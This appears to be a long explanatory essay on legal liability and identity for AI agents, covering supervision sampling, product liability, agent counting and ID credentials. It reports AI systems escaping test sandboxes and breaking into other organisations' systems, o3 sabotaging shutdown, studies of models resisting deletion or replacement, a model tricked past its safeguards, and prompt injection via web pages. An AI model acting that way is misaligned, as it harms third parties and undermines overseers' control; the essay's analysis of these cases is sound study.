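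The gap matters most when a company's AI agent injures a stranger through an act that the company neither ordered nor carelessly allowed. It doesn't affect a contract made by a shop's agent, because the customer relies on the shop's own promise and nobody needs to have committed a tort. Courts may also treat an AI system's words as the company's own. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

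One solution is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong and, if so, hold the company liable. O'Keefe calls this the fictive approach. It doesn't require a new kind of legal person. Lawyers can similarly describe a king's acts as lawful or unlawful even when he is immune from prosecution.

The comparison works for a careless turn at a junction but is less helpful when no human could have done what the agent did. O'Keefe expects agents to copy themselves, erase their own memories and deal with hundreds of people at once, and judges would struggle to decide how the law would treat a human who did that. If one man had made the same false promise to several hundred customers in a morning, as the forty sales agents did, a jury might well suspect fraud, because he would have had so many chances to notice his mistake. But each of the forty copies may have been unaware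 of what the others were saying.

The fictive approach also can't apply laws written only for AI agents, since a human could never break them. O'Keefe prefers to impose real legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that AI agents have no intentions. They argue that a court can ascribe intentions to them or apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Courts already apply objective standards to people. A driver who sincerely believed that he was driving well is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have slowed down. Kolt quotes Ayres and Balkin's related principle that people should not get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent."

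This principle works well for the delivery van, since the firm would owe the cyclist the same standard of care whether software or a person was driving. The standard is harder to set when an agent is much better than people at a job, or bad at it in unfamiliar ways. Under the Restatement, human agents with special skills must meet a higher standard. Kolt fears that the same rule for AI would discourage rich developers from building specialised agents, leaving that work to poorer companies that would build them less safely.

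### How many supervisors are enough

A victim can sue the principal for its own negligence, which avoids the question of whether software can commit wrongs. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm caused by negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. A retailer that uses an unsuitable model, gives it too many permissions and ignores complaints would probably be liable for the resulting harm.

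The rule also removes an incentive to control AI agents loosely. Employers are usually liable for the acts of employees, whom they control closely, and less often for those of independent contractors. If courts applied that distinction to AI, a deployer could reduce its liability by exercising less control. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that operators could escape liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate." Under a duty to supervise, claimants could sue operators for that failure.

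But a court would have to decide how much supervision is reasonable. Suppose an online retailer's AI agents decide 10,000 refund requests an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each decision. To check them all, the retailer would need about 83 reviewers working without breaks, and it would lose much of the benefit of using AI.

Suppose the retailer instead checks a random 1% of decisions. That is 100 an hour, which one reviewer can finish in 50 minutes. A single bad decision has only a 1% chance of being in the sample. If the agents make the same mistake *n* times, the chance that the sample includes at least one example is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

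| Times the same mistake occurs | Chance that a 1% sample includes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 63% |
| 300 | About 95% |

So a single mistake is much harder to catch at scale, although a repeated one is easier. When the reviewer finds a mistake, it also helps more than it would with human clerks, because other instances with the same model and instructions have probably misread the refund policy too, and the retailer can correct them all together.

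These figures are a little optimistic because they assume that the reviewer recognises every bad decision she sees. If she misses half of them, the chance of catching a mistake that occurs 300 times falls to about 78%. Sampling is also slow to protect customers, because on average the mistake will have occurred about 100 times before the sample first includes it. And if 300 different retailers each suffer the mistake once, somebody will probably find it, but it will look like an isolated error.

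Random checks are therefore a poor defence against rare, expensive mistakes. For those, the retailer could require a reviewer's approval before the agent acts. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 hourly requests are for large sums, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each. These 250 minutes, plus 50 for the random sample, add up to five hours of work per hour, so the retailer needs five reviewers instead of 83. A court could reasonably expect a large retailer to pay for that. The retailer would find it much harder to justify having no reviewers on the grounds that nobody could check everything.

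A further obstacle is that principals are usually liable only for harm they could have foreseen. Kolt questions whether this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how precisely a court describes it. Perhaps nobody foresaw that an agent would refund the same vacuum cleaner 300 times, but any retailer can foresee that its agents will sometimes pay people who are not entitled to a refund.

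### The agent as a faulty product

The victim may have a better claim against the developer, since product liability can make the maker of a defective product pay without proof that anyone was careless. In American law, this depends heavily on the type of defect. A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from what its maker intended, and the maker is strictly liable. If every bottle in the line is too thin, the defect is in the design, and the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is much closer to proving negligence.

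The distinction between manufacturing and design defects is hard to apply to AI. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so any fault in the weights appears in every copy and looks like a design defect. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, much like a bad ingredient. This would extend strict liability to many faults that all copies share. But after almost any accident, somebody could argue that the right training data would have prevented it, so courts would still need a test of what data was adequate.

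Herbosch also thinks lawyers exaggerate how hard it is to prove that an AI agent caused a particular harm. Courts already face this difficulty in medical negligence cases, because a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier provides it outside a commercial activity. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

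The directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. It therefore protects a person whose medical device gives the wrong dose because of an AI fault. A customer who loses only money by relying on a false promise about a warranty has to claim under other law, as does a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into.

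The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what reasonable care requires. Calo still expects negligence claims to push companies towards better controls, as they have in computer security. Anat Lior, who has written on animals and AI, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault without examining how a model works, for example when a self-driving car runs a red light.

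### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations during similar tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and left the environment with one link to the outside world. Anthropic blamed a mistake in its configuration that had left some test environments connected to the internet, even though the instructions told the models they had no internet access.

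No customer had told the models to attack Hugging Face; if one had, that customer would have been an obvious defendant. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and principal, and it had asked its models to show their hacking skills inside a test. Nobody authorised them to enter Hugging Face's systems, but that doesn't settle who should pay, because employers often have to pay for things they told their employees not to do.

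Under vicarious liability, an employer generally escapes liability only if the employee was pursuing his own purposes, which lawyers traditionally call a frolic. In 2000 the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin wrote, as quoted by Kolt, that outside science fiction a computer "will not embark on a frolic of its own". The closest human comparison might be a security tester who is sent by his firm to break into one building and also breaks into the one next door because he thinks it will help him finish the job. His employer would have some trouble arguing that this was a frolic. OpenAI might well be liable if courts judged the models' acts as if a human had done them, but no court has yet adopted that approach for AI agents.

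Criminal law is harder to apply. Lawyers at Alston & Bird (2026) and at Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, agree that a human who knowingly did the same things would probably have broken the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law mostly requires intent. Cohen and colleagues suggest relying on a provision that covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage. They think removing safeguards from a capable hacking model with some connection to the internet could count as reckless.

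The weakness in this theory is that only the damage can be reckless. The access must be intentional, and OpenAI apparently intended its models to stay inside the test. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris released his program intending it to enter other people's computers. Hugging Face would have much the same problem if it sued under the Act, because it would first have to show that somebody had violated the Act. British law may have a similar gap, and Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real harm should be a crime.

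An ordinary negligence claim looks stronger. A court could ask why OpenAI reduced the safeguards while leaving a route out, and why nobody stopped the models sooner. According to Cohen and colleagues, Hugging Face counted about 17,000 actions in under two days. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would have taken about 142 hours, or slightly more than three reviewers on duty around the clock. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) gives the period as four and a half days, in which case two reviewers would have been enough. The reviewers would have needed to recognise an attack, but the agents' speed was not a very good excuse in this instance. Anthropic found its own incidents by going back through its test records after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

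California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta claims that developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards makes the company a public nuisance, and he also accuses it of unfair business practices. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. These claims are about OpenAI's own conduct, so the state doesn't have to prove that a model committed a wrong.

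Foreseeability is likely to be a central dispute. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If that is true, OpenAI had more warning than the owner of a dog that has never bitten anyone. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the incident. The reply may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

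### Whether existing law is enough

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would fail there. The statute doesn't make companies strictly liable, however. A company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

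The federal government has mostly relied on older law. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order doesn't change what prosecutors must prove under the Act, but Cohen and colleagues think it increases the risk for companies that test AI agents with reduced safeguards.

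Some scholars think existing law needs little change. Herbosch would refine tort law instead of replacing it. He argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products, and that lawyers have wrongly come to see AI as uniquely disruptive. He finds distinctive problems mainly in very complex systems and in those that benefit many people besides the ones paying for them. A company that had to pay for all the harm such a system did, but received only part of the benefit, might use it too little.

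Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents have to work through other people's software, and that the ways programs interact already provide means of disciplining them, perhaps better ones than the rules for human agents. A bank's payment system, for example, can refuse a transfer until the account holder confirms it, however persuasive the agent is. Desai and Riedl also reject legal personhood for AI agents and insist that humans are responsible for what the agents do. Balkin made a similar argument about robots in a 2016 lecture. He said the problem was the humans, because companies use these machines to exercise power over other people, and a lawyer who concentrates on the machine may overlook the company. Schneier also wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. TidBITS reproduces his argument in *People and Companies Should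 Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*.

These arguments are persuasive for most everyday harm. A shop should honour its agent's promises, a careless deployer should be liable for the harm it causes, and courts can enforce both without a theory of machine minds. But Desai and Riedl's safeguards depend on the other software being secure, and in July the models got out by finding a flaw in the software meant to contain them.

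The critics concentrate on other cases. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms but thinks it could be made to do more. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026), Rossini finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Compensation is also uncertain when an AI driver injures the cyclist even though both the delivery firm and the developer took reasonable care. Strict product liability might help her, but she may get nothing if an American court treats the case only as one of design defect.

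The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in Congress in early December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*. The break-in at Hugging Face closely fits that description. The description fits less well when a retailer gives foolish instructions to a model that works as its developer intended, so victims of careless deployers would still rely mainly on the rules about supervision.

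## Deciding what counts as one agent

A customer can sue a shop over a promise made by its AI agent without defining the agent, because the shop is the defendant however many agents it was running. But a regulator that wants to recall, license or punish an agent must specify what the agent is, because the order has to identify what it applies to. Victims have a similar problem when agents from several companies acted together and each company blames the others.

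### How many agents were in the house

Arbel and colleagues tell a story set in 2030 about a slow home internet connection. The assistant, a Claude model, makes seventeen copies of itself. Some copies measure the network, while others consult an analysis service that runs on GPT-7. A group of small, cheap Qwen agents examine the router and look for nearby access points. Alexa, which manages the home's other devices, works with all of them. Twenty minutes later it reports that the connection could be 60% better and offers the technical details, which the householder declines to read.

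One or more of the AI agents find weaknesses in other people's routers, enter the default passwords, and connect the house to their networks, including a defence contractor's. Two FBI agents later explain that this is a felony. The householder asks Claude to investigate, and it finds that the Qwen agents, which no longer exist, had consulted MeshBoost, a network-mapping service with its own AI agents. Something that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it. MeshBoost maintains that its agents only pass on users' data.

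The number of agents in this story depends on what one counts, and so does the blame.

| What one counts | How many | Where the blame would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Models | At least three: Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen | On the developer of the model that entered the passwords, even if most copies of it never do such a thing |
| Instances | Eighteen Claudes and an unknown number of others | On one running copy, which has probably gone |
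| Conversations | As many as there were separate records of messages | On the conversation that led to the break-in, and on whoever wrote its instructions |
| Shared goals | One, if every agent was only trying to speed up the connection | On the whole group, including Claudes that did nothing but measure the network |
| Firms | Five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, Amazon and MeshBoost | On a company that may have known nothing about it |

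Even the models are hard to count. Arbel and colleagues mention that Alexa currently runs on a custom version of Claude. Alexa and the eighteen Claudes count as one model if a model includes everything derived from the same original training, but not if it includes only systems with identical weights.

Arbel and colleagues also suggest what might really have happened. Someone elsewhere in the United States had tricked an instance of GPT-7 into ignoring its safeguards and told it to take over home networks through "optimization" services. GPT-7 started fifteen Qwen agents, which set a trap that caught an innocent Claude. In that case, counting by goal is most useful because it separates GPT-7 and the fifteen Qwens from the Claude they fooled. Counting by firm would lead to OpenAI and Alibaba, neither of which had ordered an attack. But an investigator can't start by counting goals, because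 nobody knows them until the investigation is nearly over.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues want the law to establish two kinds of identity. Thin identity is a reliable link from an AI agent's act to the human or organisation behind it. The number of agents involved doesn't matter, as long as the link leads to the right person. Rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities do something similar. Arbel and colleagues expect people to resist, because anyone who runs an agent risks liability and would prefer its acts to be hard to trace. Starting another instance under a new name is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

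Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units that each have coherent goals, so that a sanction reaches the unit that acted. This is ambitious, and many lawyers doubt that it is needed. Balkin, for example, thinks the law should focus on the humans. If a human is always held responsible, a court has no reason to count the agents involved.

Arbel and colleagues reply with a hypothetical in which a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can hold only Wal-Mart liable. Wal-Mart might deserve liability if, for example, a manager had ordered the killings or could easily have prevented them. But usually the company would not have known the employee's plans, and it could not watch every employee all day. The employee knows his own plans and can easily prevent the murders by not carrying them out.

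Arbel and colleagues think AI agents are in much the same position as this employee, because nobody knows exactly what an agent is trying to do. Its goals come from its training data, from later training that rewards good conduct and finished tasks, from the deployer's and user's instructions, and from whatever it encounters as it works. They compare shaping these goals to house-training a puppy. A puppy scolded for urinating in the living room may conclude that the bedroom is fine.

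The comparison with Wal-Mart is weaker than it looks, because Wal-Mart did not make its employee and cannot alter his character, whereas a developer can retrain a model and a deployer can rewrite its instructions or take away its tools. A company that has to pay for every harm its agents do, foreseeable or not, also has a reason to use fewer of them or keep them away from dangerous work, even if it can't supervise them closely. The reply is more persuasive when the principals are hard to make pay, and Arbel and colleagues mention those who are abroad, dead, hard to find or too poor. Even then, thick identity helps only if a penalty can change what an agent does, which is a separate dispute.

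### Punishing the wrong twin

Anyone who wants to penalise AI agents directly has to identify the right one. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, fining Anna or sending her on an ethics course will have no effect on Betty.

Now suppose that each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, no matter which. Anna may then confess to Betty's wrongs so that Betty can carry on, or give Betty all her money before a court can seize it. Punishing Betty alone would not work either, because Anna could carry on in her place. The court has to treat these twins as one agent and punish both, whereas in the earlier case it should treat them as two and punish only Betty.

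A Brazilian court once ordered both of two identical twins to pay support for a child because a DNA test could not show which of them was the father and neither would admit to it.

Copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair of twins, depending on whether each copy's goal refers to that particular copy. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Philosophers call such a goal indexical, because it is about the person who has it. A model trained to be helpful might have the goal that the user gets help from anyone, or the goal of being the one that helps. If a regulator deleted one of the phone shop's forty sales agents as a warning to the rest, the warning would fail with either goal. Agents with the first goal would lose little, because the remaining thirty-nine could serve the deleted agent's customers. With the second goal, the deleted agent would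 lose everything, but its deletion would not affect what the others were trying to achieve.

### Six obstacles

Arbel and colleagues identify agents by their goals. They follow a tradition that goes back to John Locke, in which beliefs and desires belong to the same thinker if they work together to produce action. A group of AI systems counts as an agent if it behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, even if it isn't conscious. They give six reasons why such groups are hard to find.

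Swarms make it hard to decide what counts as one agent. Each of the seventeen copies in the house had its own task, and perhaps none of them had all the beliefs and aims that would explain what they did together. Cooperation across models raises the same difficulty. Claude, GPT-7, Qwen and Alexa can work towards one goal although they come from different developers, so an investigator who sorted them by developer would split up the team.

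Time creates two more obstacles. First, an agent's parts can be replaced gradually until none of the originals remain, like the planks of the ship of Theseus. A household assistant might get new weights in March, new instructions in June and a new memory in September. If a court had banned it in January, its owner could argue in December that the banned agent no longer existed. Second, agents last for different lengths of time. An instance may run for years, or only for one small task, in which case gradual replacement hardly arises. A general rule about how long an agent lasts is therefore likely to suit only some of them.

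Someone who copies an agent might copy only the weights, the weights and the instructions, or the entire conversation as well. If the original promised a customer a refund, a copy that has the whole conversation "remembers" making that promise just as well as the original does. If the two then deal with different customers, each has an equally good claim to be the agent that made the promise.

The last obstacle is that nobody can simply read an agent's goals from its weights, so investigators have to infer them from behaviour. Two instances may act alike for different reasons, or act differently to reach the same goal. Arbel and colleagues imagine two Claudes, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Both might be fairly content as long as the user flew somewhere, or each might try to stop the other.

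Researchers have started to reduce this last obstacle. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lu and colleagues asked three models to play 275 characters, from "analyst" to "ghost", and measured the models' internal activity. In one of the models, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters. That is encouraging, but an investigator would need to know what an agent was trying to achieve, which is much more specific than its type of character.

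### A forest that is one tree

Biologists have a similar difficulty with some plants. Pando, in Utah, looks like a forest of about 47,000 aspens, but the trunks are genetically identical and grow from a single root system. By some estimates it is the largest organism on Earth, at about 6,600 tons. Yet felling one trunk leaves the others standing. A gardener could also plant a cutting from Pando in another state, where it would have the same genes but separate roots, or graft a branch from an unrelated aspen onto one of Pando's trunks.

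Pando is an aspen grove whose roughly 47,000 trunks share the same genes and root system. A model's weights are rather like the genes. Two instances with the same weights have similar tendencies, but the shared weights don't give either one information about what the other is doing. A memory that several agents can read and write is more like the roots, because what one agent has learned can affect the rest. Foresters can work on Pando without deciding whether it is one tree or 47,000. They cut down a single trunk when it is about to fall on a road, but have to treat the grove when the roots are diseased.

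AI agents can share notes and training rewards as well as a model and its flaws. For example, one agent might propose a bank's payments and another approve them. If both can read the same notes, one can leave messages for the other and carry a plan from one task to the next. If their training rewarded them jointly whenever a payment went through, they have learned to help each other, which could happen even if different companies built them. A bank that wants an independent check should ask about shared models, notes and rewards. A contract that only requires "a different model" may not even rule out shared flaws, since the second model could be a lightly retrained version of the first.

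### What one talks to in a language model

Philosophers usually start from the conversation. Chalmers uses the thread of conversational memory to identify what people talk to, which he describes as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model itself as the agent partly because it doesn't change during a conversation, and partly because its behavior varies too much between conversations for one description of its character to fit.

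Treating the thread as the agent has advantages for a court, because the thread made the promise to the customer and comes with a transcript. But most threads are short, none of them owns anything, and starting another takes a second, so an injunction against a thread would be nearly worthless.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a language model has a mind that lasts even as long as a conversation. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Birch argues that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step to the next, which is too little to make a lasting mind. He calls the apparent conversation partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries forward far more than the transcript. When Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, chooses what follows the 101st token, it draws on 64,000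 separate signals from the previous 100 tokens, each a list of 128 numbers.

Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on how a model's character persists. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted from its usual assistant role into describing itself as conscious, and slightly altered the stored signals from its earlier replies without changing the transcript. They then asked each version ten times who it was. The original always said it was a "ghost in the machine", and the altered version always said it was a language model.

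This leads them to take seriously two further ways of counting minds. On the first, a big enough change of character ends one mind and starts another, even within a single conversation. On the second, the same character is one mind across all the conversations a model is having.

Courts have good reason to ignore the idea that a new character means a new mind. People who knew Phineas Gage, a railway worker, said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain, but the usual view is that he was still the same man. Likewise, a deployer should not escape responsibility because its agent's personality changed halfway through a sale. The idea that one character can exist across many conversations is more useful. If a model takes on the same dangerous character with thousands of users, a regulator could order the developer to train that character out instead of withdrawing the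 whole model.

### Whether models treat copies as themselves

Some tests offer evidence about which pair of twins AI agents resemble. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. As Arbel and colleagues recount, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down the machine rather than the model. When the researchers added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again, all the models that had already resisted did so more.

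Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. This is rather weak evidence, because the added warning also made the shutdown sound permanent and more important. A better test would tell the model that a copy will survive.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, came closer to doing this. They took five models with public weights and trained separate versions of each to identify with the weights, the running instance, the whole family of related models, the goal, or the preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short questions and answers about what "I" refers to and when it ends. The answers expressed no wishes or values. Hao and Ho then gave the models a series of hypothetical decisions. In one, an operator proposed to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to an exact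 duplicate running elsewhere. In another, the replacement was an unrelated model that could do the job equally well.

| What the model identifies with | Regards an exact duplicate as itself | Accepts replacement by a duplicate | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
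| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

Without special training, the models almost never regarded a duplicate as themselves, and they accepted an unrelated replacement slightly more often than an identical one, which doesn't look much like concern for copies. After training, the models that identified with their weights mostly accepted deletion if a duplicate survived and refused it if none did, like the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds. A surviving duplicate made little difference to the models that identified with the running instance, which resembled the Betty who cares nothing for her sister.

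Arbel and colleagues treat the structure of an agent's goals as something the law has to discover and follow. Hao and Ho's results suggest that developers can also set that structure with fairly little training, and might do so by accident. Hao and Ho point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's public documents on how their models should behave don't specify what a model's "I" refers to.

What a model identifies with could have practical consequences. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly to reduce the risk that they will resist being shut down. Arbel and colleagues observe that this can work only if the agent cares about its weights. Judging by Hao and Ho's figures, the promise might reassure a model that identified with its weights, but not one that identified with the instance. But the model that identified with its weights was also over three times as likely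 as an untrained one to approve an unneeded copy of itself.

What counts as one agent could also matter when a regulator withdraws a model that has already helped to build its successor. When models chose how to train a successor, those without special training put the operator in charge 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so only 41% to 46% of the time, and they made the successor a continuation of themselves about as often.

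All of these were answers to multiple-choice questions, and no model could actually copy itself or resist anything. One of the five untrained models also declined to decide in most of the replacement scenarios, so the untrained averages for those scenarios are less reliable. Palisade's evidence is more convincing because it measured what models did, but the models it tested are now well out of date.

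### Choosing the unit by the job

Courts can decide what counts as one agent before philosophers agree on an answer. Beckmann and Butlin think there may be no single correct answer, and they mention a proposal by Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt to count language models at different levels in different contexts. People already do this with cars. A manufacturer recalls every car of a model, an inspector fails one car, and an insurer pays out on behalf of whoever was driving it.

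A court or regulator could therefore first ask what its order should change, then choose the smallest unit that includes everything with the problem, provided someone can act on that unit. Legislators sometimes skip this step. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade human control, but Arbel and colleagues complain that it doesn't specify how to attribute an evasion when the model runs as millions of instances.

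For recalls, the unit should normally be the model, because a fault in the weights is in every copy. But a recall can cover too much. Suppose 2,000 businesses run agents on one model, and a fault does harm only in the 100 that let their agents move money. Recalling the model would also stop the agents at the 1,900 businesses where the fault does no harm, while suspending only the business that reported a loss would leave 99 others exposed. The regulator should instead order all users of the model to stop letting it move money. A recall can also cover too little if it names one set of weights and a developer has sold a lightly retrained version with the same fault under another name.

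The deployment is the better unit for licences. It consists of a model and the instructions, tools, memory and permissions that one deployer has given it, all of which affect how dangerous the agent is. A deployer could win approval for one agent and then replace it piece by piece, so the licence should say which changes require a new application. An English pub keeps its licence when it hires new bar staff, but needs another one if it moves across the road. An AI agent should probably need a new licence if its weights or permissions change, but not if its greeting is reworded.

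For compensation, the unit should be an organisation or a person, because the money has to come from somebody who owns it. But a court may choose the richest company involved even though that company could not have prevented the harm, or a business may put its agents into a subsidiary that has no money to pay victims. Compensation also doesn't correct the fault by itself, so if a judge looks no further than the organisation, the same agent may cause harm again.

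None of these orders requires thick identity, which a court needs only to penalise the agent itself. Even then, Arbel and colleagues would rather avoid counting agents. They would give groups of agents companies to run, and they expect agents with shared goals to end up in the same company.

In the house case, a regulator could recall the Qwen model if tests showed that it tended to enter default passwords, and suspend MeshBoost's licence if its service had been steering agents towards other people's routers. A court could order the firm or person at fault to compensate the defence contractor. Neither would have to decide how many agents there had been. The unclaimed build of Claude is harder to deal with because it has no known deployer to sue or suspend, and recalling Claude would inconvenience millions of people over what may have been one person's copy, or another model using Claude's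 name.

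## Tracing an action to a responsible person

In the story of the slow internet connection, the FBI could not find out who was running the unclaimed build of Claude. They could have traced a car by its number plate, which provides what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. Researchers have been designing equivalents for AI agents since at least 2024, and some of the parts already work.

### Plates, chips and passports

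A number plate matches a register entry with the keeper's name and address. The plate doesn't show who was driving, so British law makes the keeper tell the police who was. Dog owners in England have to microchip their dogs and keep their contact details up to date in a database, so that a warden who picks up a stray can scan the chip and phone them. A passport has a photograph, which links the document to one face.

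These tags work because each stays with one animal or car. A dog's puppies don't inherit its chip. Criminals do copy number plates, but the police can check the number the manufacturer stamped on the chassis, which will match the registration for only one of the two cars.

An AI agent has nothing like a chassis to carry a permanent identifier. Its deployer can write an identifier into its instructions, but anyone who copies the agent also copies the identifier and can then delete it. The phone shop's forty sales agents might all have had the same identifier, which would have been enough to find the shop but not the agent that had dealt with a particular customer.

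A deployer can also abandon an identifier once it has a bad record. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "identity shedding". The agent keeps what it has learned and the money it has made, but starts again under a new name without its old reputation, debts or sanctions. The paper proposes a credential that nobody can transfer, which would stop a deployer from buying another agent's good record but not from abandoning a bad one. To prevent that, banks and shops would also have to be wary of agents with no record, much as insurers charge new drivers more.

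Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made one of the first detailed proposals in *IDs for AI Systems*. They modeled it on aircraft tail numbers, which can be used to look up a particular aircraft's maintenance and incident history. Each instance of an AI system would have a unique identifier, linked to information such as the deployer's name, safety tests and earlier incidents. The ID could also list the instance that started it and any instances it started. An investigator who caught one agent in a large influence campaign could then trace the campaign back to the agent that launched it.

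Before relying on an agent's ID, a shop would need to know that nobody had altered it in transit, that the claimed issuer had issued it, and that it belonged to the agent presenting it. Encryption and digital signatures deal fairly well with the first two. The third is harder to check because somebody can attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, and thought services should still admit agents without them, perhaps with a cap on how many requests those agents could make.

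A follow-up led by Chan, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), made IDs part of a larger plan for shared systems that would attribute actions to agents, shape how agents interact with one another, and detect and remedy harm. As of August 2026, detecting and remedying harm was still the least developed of these three functions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

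### What a credential proves

A credential is a digital document that an issuer has signed and others can check. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews about 80 sources on credentials and related standards for AI agents. It concludes that identity systems built for people can't simply be extended to agents, because people and agents differ in four ways.

| | A person | An AI agent |
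|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | A living body | Weights, instructions and credentials, all of which somebody can change |
| How long it lasts | Continuously, through sleep and changes of job | The model may last, but its working context often starts afresh |
| How to check it | Face, fingerprints or irises | No stable feature, and the same input can lead to different behaviour |
| Legal standing | Rights of its own | None; it acts on authority from a person or organisation |

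People also use "the agent's identity" for several different things: the model, the model as a deployer has configured it, the program running on a particular machine, and the authority a principal has given it. Checking one of these doesn't check the others. Otsuka and colleagues say that current methods authenticate the container and not the content. For example, a certificate may correctly show that a bank's own program is running on the bank's own server, with a valid signature and matching weights, while the agent is obeying instructions that a criminal hid in a web page.

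A credential can prove what an agent is but not what it will do next, just as a driving licence doesn't prove that its holder is sober. But the driver is at least the same person who passed the test, whereas a deployer can rewrite an agent's instructions an hour after somebody has checked it.

Identifying an agent doesn't predict how it will behave, which Otsuka and colleagues treat as the most basic gap in the field. This gap matters a great deal to a bank deciding whether to let an agent move money, but much less to someone who has already lost money and wants to know whom to sue. A number plate likewise helps trace a car's owner even though it doesn't predict crashes.

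### From the principal to the act

Otsuka and colleagues found no single standard that covers the whole life of an agent's identity, but the separate pieces fit together into a scheme that does. Suppose an engineering firm in Leeds uses an AI agent to arrange a conference in Manchester for £20,000.

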